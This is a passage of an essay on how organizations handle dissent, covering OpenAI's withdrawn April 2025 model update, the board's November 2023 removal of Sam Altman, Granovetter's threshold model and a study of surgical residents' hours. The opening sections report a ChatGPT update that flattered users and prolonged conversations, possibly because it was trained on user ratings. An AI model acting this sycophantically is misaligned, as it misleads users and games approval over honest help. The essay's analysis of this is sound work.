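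OpenAI's automated tests of a model update looked good, and users in the trial liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI describes its choice as whether to hold back the update despite the good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." This framing puts the burden of proof on the testers, who have to overcome favorable results with evidence the company has already labeled subjective. OpenAI could as easily have asked whether to release a model that its most experienced testers distrusted, based on measurements that did not cover their concerns.

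OpenAI completed the launch on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and concluded that the testers had noticed a problem its other measurements missed. The software developer Simon Willison agreed in a blog post, writing that the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks (Willison, 2025).

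The trials were incomplete and probably also biased toward a good result. One suspected cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI then judged the resulting model by users' reactions. A model trained to please users was likely to do well on that test, so the good result was weak evidence against the testers' complaint.

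Objectors play a larger part in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the update prolonged conversations too readily and praised users too lavishly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's account says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both could be true if staff discussed the problem on Slack but did not enter it as a finding in the review. In that case, the objection reached the decision-makers in a milder form than staff had voiced among themselves, as Thiokol's objection did on its way up through NASA.

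The comparison with the shuttle is limited because OpenAI could reverse its decision in a day. When a mistake is easy to undo, releasing a product and watching what happens can be reasonable, provided the company notices harm quickly and has something safe to go back to. The version that OpenAI restored had itself been "too sycophant-y," a phrase Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote from a post by the chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's recent updates.

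### What OpenAI changed, and what happened next

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behavior, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations.

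The promise to block launches changes the burden of proof, because a tester's misgivings can now hold up a release even without quantitative evidence. Testers still don't have stop authority, which is the right, granted in advance, to halt work without first persuading anyone. They can give a reason to stop, but someone else decides.

Later events in 2025 support part of this, because OpenAI evidently worked on the behavior it had missed. In August it made GPT-5 the default model, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

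The company still had reason to want higher usage. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. That target doesn't break the promise made in May, but it gives managers a new reason to want the results of user trials to outweigh objections.

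To show that it keeps the promise, OpenAI would have to hold back a model that had good figures but drew objections from testers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe no such case. One may have happened without outsiders hearing of it, since a company has little reason to publicize a postponed launch.

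## Giving reasons: the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their legal power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, but gave the staff almost no evidence that he deserved it. Four days later they agreed to take him back. Their position was nearly the reverse of that of Thiokol's engineers, who had evidence but no authority to decide whether the shuttle flew.

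A board can usually dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in them, without proving misconduct. Employees may instead expect anyone who removes a successful leader to show what the leader did wrong. OpenAI's board acted on its loss of confidence and prepared very little for people who expected it to show wrongdoing.

Much of the evidence about the dispute comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, filed in 2024. He alleged that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in 2026. By then, lawyers had deposed Altman, the directors who dismissed him and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, according to The Verge's highlights of *Musk v. Altman*. Several witnesses run AI companies or own shares in OpenAI, so their recollections are most useful where messages from the time support them.

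### November 16 to 22, 2023

OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit company. The board's six members were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University.

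- On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes it along with other evidence from the trial.
- On Friday, Altman learned of the decision on a video call, which he joined from a hotel room in Las Vegas. OpenAI announced it that afternoon. The board also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to keep his job. He resigned within hours, writing to employees, "Based on today's news, I quit," as Fortune (2023) reported.
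- Over the weekend, the board discussed bringing Altman back but could not agree terms with him. On Sunday night it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.
- On Monday, Sutskever joined the hundreds of employees who had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft.
- On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. OpenAI made this public late that night, when it was already Wednesday on the East Coast. D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new members, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers, and the other directors left.

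### "Not consistently candid"

OpenAI (2023) announced on Friday that a "deliberative review process" had led the board to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." OpenAI said this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities, and that the board no longer had confidence in him.

The directors said that Altman had been "not consistently candid" and removed him, but they gave no example of anything he had said or concealed. The phrase is a polite way to accuse someone of lying, and people who hear that their boss has lied want to know what about. Employees could imagine a financial fraud, a personal scandal, a dangerous discovery in the laboratory or a quarrel over how fast to release products, which would all call for very different reactions.

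The rest of the announcement gave them some reason to think about safety. The directors restated OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all humanity. They praised Murati's experience in AI governance and noted that she already led the safety teams. They did not say that Altman had endangered anyone. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) reported that by Monday, one leading theory was that the directors feared Altman was commercializing the technology before proper safeguards were in place.

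The reference to a deliberative review also led people to expect that someone had gathered evidence, put it to Altman and reached a finding. Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience.

The directors may have kept the announcement short partly because they did not expect to need a longer one. When a lawyer asked Sutskever about a press report that he had expected employees to cheer, he said he had not, "but I have not expected them to feel strongly either way."

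### The explanations that followed

Over the weekend the company told employees that the dismissal was caused by a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. It said the board had not acted because of "malfeasance" or over how OpenAI handled its finances, business, safety, security or privacy.

The weekend explanation probably made the board's position worse. It ruled out nearly every reason an employee might have accepted for dismissing a chief executive without warning. The remaining reason, a breakdown in communications, was much milder than Friday's accusation that Altman had lacked candor, because a breakdown can be anyone's fault. Companies usually deal with one through a difficult conversation or a change in procedure, so someone who accepted the explanation had good reason to think the board had overreacted.

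On Sunday the directors explained the dismissal again, calling it "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI." They said Altman's behavior and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. This statement made the charge serious again and showed why candor mattered to a board, but it still gave no example. Skeptical employees had now heard three explanations in three days and could not check any of them. The board's account lacked what Benford and Snow call empirical credibility, because its supporters had no evidence they could cite.

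Murati would not endorse the Sunday statement. She told Nadella in a text message that she was not putting her name on it.

### Sutskever's memo

The directors did have evidence, which Sutskever described in a deposition on October 1, 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of his testimony. After he complained about Altman to the three independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent all three a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

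Ilya Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing message because he worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear."

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo's allegations one by one and asked Sutskever whether he had spoken to the people named. Sutskever repeatedly answered that he had not, explaining that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had believed Murati.

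One allegation was that Y Combinator, the startup investment firm that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behavior. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, has since said that the firm did not fire Altman but asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI. If the directors had called Graham, they would have learned that the claim was open to dispute, though the call might not have settled the matter.

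Another allegation has stronger support. According to the memo, Altman misrepresented to Murati what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about sending the GPT-4 Turbo model to the safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. Sutskever had not asked Kwon, and conceded that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. But Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had told her the legal department considered the review unnecessary, and that this was untrue. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that she had compared Altman's account with Kwon's and found that they did not match.

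The memo had some value, but the directors could not tell its strong parts from its weak ones without inquiring further. Sutskever had suggested in it that they talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had. He told the lawyers that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation."

### Murati and the problem of legitimacy

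The directors needed someone who had the staff's trust to vouch for the decision. Toner and McCauley came from outside the company, and Sutskever testified that even he had not dealt with either of them often that year. Murati ran research, products and safety, and had supplied much of the evidence.

She also had serious criticisms of Altman. At the trial, jurors watched a recording in which she said he told one person one thing and another the opposite, and was "creating chaos." But she testified that she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She feared the company would fall apart.

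Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was the person who could do that, and said she was watching to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner also complained that Murati had no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to Altman's dismissal.

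The board wanted Murati's support to make the decision acceptable to staff, but she wanted it to be acceptable before she supported it. Her reluctance is easy to understand if she had offered her complaints as problems for Altman to fix and did not believe they justified removing him. In September 2022 she had written a list of them, with proposals for how he could do better, and had apparently given it to him directly.

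Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the directors counted on Mira Murati's support but did not tell her why they had dismissed Altman when they asked her to replace him. They eventually explained, and early on Monday she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons." By then she hoped Nadella could help undo the decision, and her name soon appeared first on the employees' letter.

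### How the removal became a "coup"

A rival description of the dismissal, as a coup, appeared the same day in the headline of SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). By Saturday evening, Oreskovic's *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (2023) referred to a "boardroom coup," in quotation marks. According to the Piedmont Exedra's report from the courtroom, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Her testimony is evidence of what the directors heard but does not prove what was said on those calls, and journalists may well have chosen the word independently.

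The framing of the removal as a coup lasted. When Toner gave her side in a podcast interview in May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported her reasons for "the coup" and called the four directors "plotters," so readers got her explanation in her opponents' terms.

The word suited what people could see. Employees did not know why the board had removed Altman, but they knew how it had done so. Four directors had acted without telling the chair, the staff or the largest investor, and announced the decision on a Friday afternoon. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor whom MacLellan interviewed, said this timing gave employees no chance to talk the change through and "just looks fishy." She also thought the board might have been right to dismiss Altman but might have undermined its own goals by the way it did it.

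Sutskever later testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." A plotter might wait for this reason, but so might someone who believed that a friendly board would never act. Sutskever also had a personal grievance, since Altman had allegedly promised both him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, control over the direction of research. He recalled a call that weekend between the directors and the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about merging the companies and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. He opposed the idea, did not know which side had proposed it, and said the talks were extremely brief.

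On the other hand, a coup normally means seizing power without the right to it, and the directors had the right to dismiss Altman. None of them took his job, and the independent directors owned no shares in the company. They replaced him with one of his executives, who soon tried to reinstate him.

### Toner's remark about destroying the company

After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives met the board and argued that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and that she put it "even more directly than that."

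Sutskever was answering a question from OpenAI's lawyer, and he still had a financial interest in the company. But Toner had taken much the same position in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. Kylie Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports that a company lawyer warned Toner she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign and OpenAI collapsed. Toner saw this as intimidation, and insisted that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission."

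This reading of OpenAI's founding documents is hard to fault. The nonprofit's purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, and the company was a means to that end. The Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, even commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Directors who preserved the company even when it endangered the nonprofit's purpose would be failing in their duty.

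Sutskever accepted that destroying OpenAI could serve the mission in extreme circumstances, but his answer for November 2023 was "definitely" no. The executives were presumably also asking about the situation at that time. Toner's reply established that the company's survival did not always come first, but it did not explain why this dispute was worth risking the company.

The statement also fit poorly with the board's other explanations. Only a grave danger could make losing the company acceptable, and employees had just read that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety. Anyone who put the two statements together could conclude that the directors were ready to wreck OpenAI over a breakdown in communications.

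People who already suspected the directors of zealotry now had less reason to doubt their suspicion. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Toner's reply was the opposite of frame realignment because she told people who had spent years building a company that the mission might not require the company.

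Marcus points out in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the directors gave up their own seats and reinstated Altman rather than let OpenAI dissolve. This is good evidence that they wanted the company to survive, but employees didn't have that evidence until the dispute was over.

### The case for saying little

The directors had reasons for their secrecy, some of them good. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's reporting, they stayed quiet in large part to protect Murati, because Altman could have worked out from the details that she had supplied them. But this cannot explain why they at first kept their reasons for removing Altman from Murati herself. They also had evidence that did not depend on her. For example, Toner had found that Altman claimed safety-board approval for three enhancements to GPT-4 when that board had approved only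 one.

The directors also had legal reasons to say little. A detailed public accusation of lying can lead to a defamation suit, and some of the memo's claims were secondhand gossip that no careful lawyer would have let them publish. The threat to Toner over her legal duties probably also discouraged them from speaking. But they had already publicly questioned Altman's honesty. Adding one or two incidents they knew about firsthand would have increased the legal risk somewhat and made the charge far easier to believe. Toner gave two such examples in her podcast interview six months later. She said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

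The board members' greatest fear was that Altman would outmaneuver them. The Verge's *Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired* quotes Toner as saying it was clear to all of them that "as soon as Sam had any inkling" of their plans, he would do everything in his power to stop them. His return within days suggests that they had judged his influence correctly. But secrecy may not have been the best response, because a dismissal that nobody could understand was also easier for him to reverse than any other kind.

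The fear of a leak is a good argument for secrecy before the vote, but a weak one after Friday's call, when Altman knew enough to fight back. From then on, the directors' silence mainly kept information from the people they had to persuade.

Secrecy also made it harder for the directors to investigate, though they may not have noticed this. Anyone they interviewed might have alerted Altman, so the safest course was to interview hardly anyone. That left them with allegations they had not checked and could not safely publish. They might have avoided this problem by suspending Altman while outsiders investigated. A suspension would have fitted what they knew at the time, which was that they no longer trusted him and had some evidence to support their distrust. Staff might still have revolted, but the directors would have been asking them to wait for findings rather than accept a conclusion without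 seeing the reasons for it.

### Altman's side, and the WilmerHale review

Altman denies that he is dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When Musk's lawyer put it to him that business associates had called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

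Altman's case rests on more than his own word. The directors dismissed him without hearing his answer to any of the allegations. Toner has acknowledged that he could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for a single incident, and said that the accumulation of incidents destroyed her trust. Some of the explanations may have been true. OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a modest research preview before its release, which makes the failure to tell the board look more careless than deceitful. During the crisis, Altman also texted Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps," although by then he was also making plans with Nadella.

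The accusations also have support beyond the directors' word. Futurism's *Under Oath* reproduces sworn testimony in which Murati, who wanted Altman to stay, was asked whether he had been candid with her by the fall of 2023. After a long pause, she answered, "not always." Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about how ChatGPT was released, though she now works for one of Musk's companies. Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's return, but he testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, and he did not say that he had stopped believing his memo.

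The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted "without a full inquiry," had given Altman no opportunity to address its concerns, and had not expected to destabilize the company. They also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, that trust had broken down, and that Friday's announcement had accurately stated their reasons.

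The finding that helped Altman most was that his conduct "did not mandate removal." This finding is narrow, because very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive, and directors may reasonably dismiss someone they could also have kept. WilmerHale's lawyers did not say, at least in the summary, that the removal was unjustified. Which side the review supports again depends on the burden of proof. It supports the board if a sincere loss of confidence was enough, and Altman if the board needed proof of conduct that left it no choice.

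The review is also limited because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, and also that he was too far removed by then to judge the investigation.

### Was it a safety intervention?

On the plainest reading of the record, the board did not remove Altman over safety. The company told staff that safety practices had nothing to do with the decision. WilmerHale found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. Toner said in December 2023 that the issue was trust, not AI safety, and that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI down. Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related." Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, says Altman's allies spread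 a false story that safety advocates tried to destroy OpenAI.

Yet some of the information the directors could not trust Altman to give them was about safety. The allegations about GPT-4's enhancements and GPT-4 Turbo both concern whether models had gone through review. Toner said in her podcast interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could not know how well they worked. Those processes were new, and Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported Toner's testimony that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher." During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and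 just did not want his "hand on agi."

These statements are compatible if the directors were worried about supervision. They thought they could not do their job, which included noticing dangerous products, while relying on a chief executive whose reports they doubted. They did not think a particular product was about to hurt someone. A factory inspector who gets unreliable readings has a safety problem even if no machine is broken. In that sense the removal was an indirect safety intervention, and calling it a response to a specific hazard would have been false.

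The removal was hard to explain because the directors could not honestly claim an emergency and were unwilling to describe the misconduct. Staff therefore heard neither of the justifications they might have recognized. The company's weekend message added to the difficulty by ruling out safety as a reason, even though one of the directors' complaints was about false reports on safety reviews.

The board could have given staff an accurate and specific reason. On Friday afternoon, a director could have told them that Altman had reported three safety approvals when there was only one, that this was part of a pattern, and that a board unable to rely on such reports cannot oversee a company building AGI. This would have connected candor to safety through a checkable fact. Altman might have answered that it was a paperwork mix-up, and many employees might have believed him, but the argument would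 then have been about whether his reports were true.

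## How staff come to take a side together

By mid-afternoon on Monday, November 20, 2023, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 95 percent of the company's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Unlike people answering an opinion poll, who are questioned separately, most of the employees who signed must have known that colleagues had already done so. The total therefore depended on how they responded to one another as well as on what each of them thought of the dismissal.

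### Private judgement and perceived consensus

In *The "Macro" and the "Micro" of Legitimacy*, Bitektine and Haack (2015) divide legitimacy into "propriety", one person's own approval of an action, and "validity", the extent to which a group appears to agree that the action is appropriate. Nobody can observe validity directly, so people infer it from what colleagues say and do, and from the media, regulators and courts. An employee therefore has both a private judgement of an action and a perceived consensus, a belief about what most colleagues think of it.

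Believing that others agree can change a person's private judgement, because adopting the common view takes less effort than working out one's own. Bitektine and Haack treat this as the usual way people judge things. People are more likely to think for themselves when they will have to answer for their opinion, already know the subject, have time, or see others openly debating the matter.

Perceived consensus can also change what people say without changing what they privately think. Someone who disagrees weighs the consequences of speaking up, and may keep quiet or voice agreement. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. Bitektine and Haack cite his work on totalitarian countries, where critics of the government risk accusations of treason. They add a milder example of their own, hockey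 fans, who are expected not to criticize the local team however badly it plays.

Colleagues can't easily tell whether someone has been persuaded or is just going along, and either way the next person sees more agreement. Apparent unanimity can therefore hide a lot of disagreement. On the night before the Challenger launch, nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, although Thiokol's engineers had argued against the launch earlier that evening.

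Some people hide their views because they fear punishment, and others do so for the sake of money, status or a better job. An event may therefore free only one of these groups to speak. If an intimidating manager leaves, employees who feared that manager may start to object, but those hoping for a promotion may stay silent. Bitektine and Haack argue that the more people hold back out of fear, the more likely the apparent consensus is to collapse suddenly.

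An advocate in a framing contest can therefore try to win support by making colleagues believe that others agree, without arguing the merits. The advocate can say that everyone else already agrees or that there is no alternative, or can arrange for a seemingly independent person to repeat the message. A prominent dissenter has the opposite effect, because people who see the consensus contradicted are more likely to examine the action for themselves. Bitektine and Haack built this theory from other researchers' experiments and case studies, and did not measure how often employees hide their opinions.

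### The threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how individual willingness to act adds up to a collective result. The model covers choices between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people choose each one. His main example was joining a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but the model also applies to strikes, voting and walking out of a boring lecture. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will.

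Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, but the same model applies to ten employees deciding whether to sign an open letter. Each employee's threshold is the number of signatures they need to see before adding their own. Suppose the thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one employee at each. The employee with threshold 0 signs without waiting for anyone, that signature is enough for the employee with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have signed.

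If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the employee whose threshold is 1, the employee with threshold 0 still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures, so the letter ends with only one signature.

In general, the number of signatures after the next round equals the number of people whose thresholds are no higher than the current count. If *S*(*t*) is the count after round *t*, and *F*(*s*) is the number of people with a threshold of *s* or less, then *S*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*S*(*t*)). The count stops growing when *F*(*S*) = *S*. In the original office, *F*(1) is 2, so a second person signs after the first, but in the altered office *F*(1) is 1, so the count stays at one.

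The average threshold is 4.5 in the original office and 4.6 in the altered one, so a survey of willingness to sign would barely distinguish them. Granovetter imagined how newspapers would describe two crowds that differed by one person. If the whole crowd rioted, they would blame "radicals," and if only one person did, they would describe a "demented troublemaker" watched by "solid citizens." He warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes." Macy and Evtushenko, who have since revised the model, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in acting to how that interest is distributed.

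A threshold is also different from an opinion, because it combines everything a person expects to gain or lose by acting. An employee with a threshold of 9 might dislike the letter and sign only to avoid being the only one who hadn't. Another with the same threshold might agree with every word but be afraid to sign early. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers because those without tenure have more to lose, regardless of what either group thinks of the pay offer. Ten signatures could come from ten people with thresholds of 0, or from one such person and nine who wouldn't have signed unless others had.

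The spread of thresholds can matter as much as the average. Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied the standard deviation, or spread. As it increased toward about 12.2, the number who ended up rioting rose gradually to six. Just past that point, the number jumped to nearly 100. By this logic, if employees at two companies are equally willing to protest on average, a petition could still get a handful of signatures at one company and nearly everyone's at the other.

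Friendship also changes the result. Suppose an employee will sign once half of a 100-person company has signed, and 48 people have. The employee knows 20 colleagues, 15 of whom have signed, and gives each of the 20 twice the weight of a stranger. The signers then count as 15 × 2 + 33 = 63 out of a weighted total of 20 × 2 + 80 = 120, or 52.5 percent, so the employee signs.

But an evenly spaced chain of thresholds is fragile. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose residents have evenly spread thresholds, 37 percent will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14 percent will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. Just over half will therefore end with one rioter or none. When Granovetter's colleagues simulated the influence of friends on an evenly spaced crowd, the most common result under most settings was a single rioter instead of 100.

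When almost everyone in a large workforce signs a letter, many of them were probably ready to sign early, rather than forming a long chain in which each employee waited for exactly one more person to sign. They may have been ready because they agreed with the letter or because signing had few downsides for them, and the total isn't enough to tell which.

Granovetter took thresholds as given and deliberately did not explain where people's preferences come from. In a framing contest, people try to change one another's preferences, so thresholds may change while signatures are still being collected.

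### The OpenAI staff letter

The employees who signed the letter demanded that OpenAI's board reinstate Altman and then resign, and they threatened to follow him and Greg Brockman to Microsoft. They also complained, in a passage quoted in a commentary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with" its mission. Helen Toner had made that remark to a group of executives, and it had become a grievance for the whole staff.

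Platformer put the workforce at more than 700, so 95 percent means at least 665 people. Foley & Lardner later gave the share as over 90 percent. To estimate the signers' thresholds, one would need to know when each person signed and how many names they could see. Four hundred signatures added before the letter circulated widely would be better evidence of strong independent support than the same number added after the company's leaders had signed.

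Some prominent people signed early enough to influence others. Murati's name soon headed the list, and Sutskever signed on Monday. Employees who were still hesitating could see that two of the people the board had relied on most now opposed it. Not signing then meant siding with directors who seemed likely to lose, when hardly any senior colleagues were doing so.

Employees had also heard much more from one side than the other. At a staff meeting after Altman's dismissal, Sutskever suggested that the board had acted "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity." Some employees took this to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. But the company ruled out safety as a reason in a message that weekend, and on Sunday night Emmett Shear, whom the board had chosen to run the company, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety."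 Anyone inclined to support the board on safety grounds now had little to cite. Meanwhile, Altman and his allies coordinated their posts on X, which in Platformer's view made him look like a deposed elected official about to return to office.

These were poor conditions for independent judgement, because employees had only a weekend to decide and most had no way to check the disputed facts.

Signing carried less risk than most threats to resign. People who threaten to quit usually risk unemployment, but Microsoft was setting up a research division for Altman and Brockman to run. The dismissal had also derailed a planned sale of employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation, and Foley & Lardner considers it understandable that staff would oppose anything that disrupted it. Both facts would have lowered people's thresholds for signing, whatever they thought of Altman's honesty.

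The later lawsuit revealed in detail what two of the signers privately thought. Sutskever, whose memo had accused Altman of lying, testified that he signed to save the company. Murati, the other signer, had supplied much of the memo's evidence. Neither is typical, since lawyers questioned them because they were at the center of the dispute. But they show that a person could sign the letter defending Altman while believing much of the case against him.

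Even an employee who worried about safety and sympathized with the board had a reason to sign the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. OpenAI's directors could halt its work on artificial general intelligence, but they would have no say over that work if the staff continued it at Microsoft. An employee who thought the threat was real might have preferred Altman at OpenAI, with some outside supervision, to Altman at Microsoft with none.

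Staff opinion about the outcome was probably less uniform than the list of names suggests. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she had been concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, the Piedmont Exedra reported. An employee could hold that view whether or not they had wanted Altman back.

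The support for Altman may still have been mostly sincere. Platformer described him as a popular leader whom the board could not have beaten even if it had explained itself well. An anonymous survey on Friday night, before the letter existed, would have been a better measure of how many employees objected to the dismissal itself.

### Shorter hours for surgeons

Katherine Kellogg, who studies organizations at MIT, collected people's private opinions before a dispute began. She followed hospitals as they responded to a rule limiting surgical residents (doctors training in surgery) to 80 hours of work a week. To make patients safer and improve residents' lives, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education announced the limit in 2002 and enforced it from July 2003. Surgical residents had been working 100 to 120 hours a week, and in the first year only a third of general surgery programs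 kept their most junior residents within the limit.

Kellogg (2009), in *Operating Room*, compared two teaching hospitals in the same region, which she called Advent and Bayshore. They did similar work and had surgical programs of about the same size. She observed them for 15 months, starting three months before the hospitals introduced their plans for shorter hours.

The hospitals adopted nearly the same plan. Each added a team of residents to work overnight, so that interns (first-year residents) could go home at about 7 p.m. instead of 9 p.m. and arrive at 6 a.m. instead of 4 a.m. For this to work, interns had to hand their unfinished routine tasks to the night team, some of whom were senior to them. Surgical custom forbade both handing off routine work and asking a senior resident to do it.

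Both sides claimed to be protecting patients. Opponents argued that one doctor should follow a patient from surgery to discharge, because details get lost when work changes hands. Supporters replied that a team could provide the same continuity. Opponents also believed a surgeon should be an "iron man" who trusted nobody and practically lived in the hospital.

Before the change, 12 of the 28 more senior residents whom Kellogg interviewed confidentially at Advent supported it, as did 11 of the 17 at Bayshore. The interns, who stood to gain most, numbered 20 at Advent and 23 at Bayshore. If private support decided such contests, Bayshore should have had at least as good a chance of success as Advent.

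At first the plan failed at both hospitals. Senior opponents gossiped about interns who tried to hand off work, and some staff surgeons gave those interns less teaching in the operating room. When supporters pressed harder, opponents on the night team claimed to forget tasks, and opponents among the chief residents, who led the patient-care teams, blamed the interns. But by the time practices had settled, interns at Advent handed off routine work in 91 percent of the 35 shift changes Kellogg tracked, compared with none of 30 at Bayshore.

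### Places to meet

Kellogg attributes the difference to where supporters could talk. At both hospitals, supporters ate lunch together and chatted in hallways, out of their opponents' hearing. They swapped stories of defiance and complained about the "old school" residents, which helped them believe that others would join them. However, the members of a patient-care team could almost never all have lunch together, because somebody was always in surgery.

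Advent's teams also met every evening to review their patients, usually in a conference room or a quiet part of a ward. In some months, a team happened to include only supporters and interns, so they could decide, with everyone present, how to divide the work. In one meeting, a night resident offered to write the patient notes so the intern wouldn't have to come in early. He warned that he couldn't do it on very busy nights, and the chief resident agreed that the notes could wait on those days.

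Supporters on such teams identified practical problems together in 61 percent of the 31 evening meetings for which Kellogg had detailed notes, and negotiated solutions in 55 percent. They did neither in the 149 lunch-table and call-room conversations she recorded at the two hospitals. At Bayshore, even a team of supporters had no private meeting, because teams held their evening reviews in a lounge where other residents were using the computers, and often one member joined only by phone.

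In Granovetter's terms, the evening meetings lowered people's thresholds by showing them what their colleagues intended to do. An intern who hands off work alone is likely to suffer for it, but the risk is much smaller if the night resident has already agreed to take the work and the chief has agreed to defend the arrangement.

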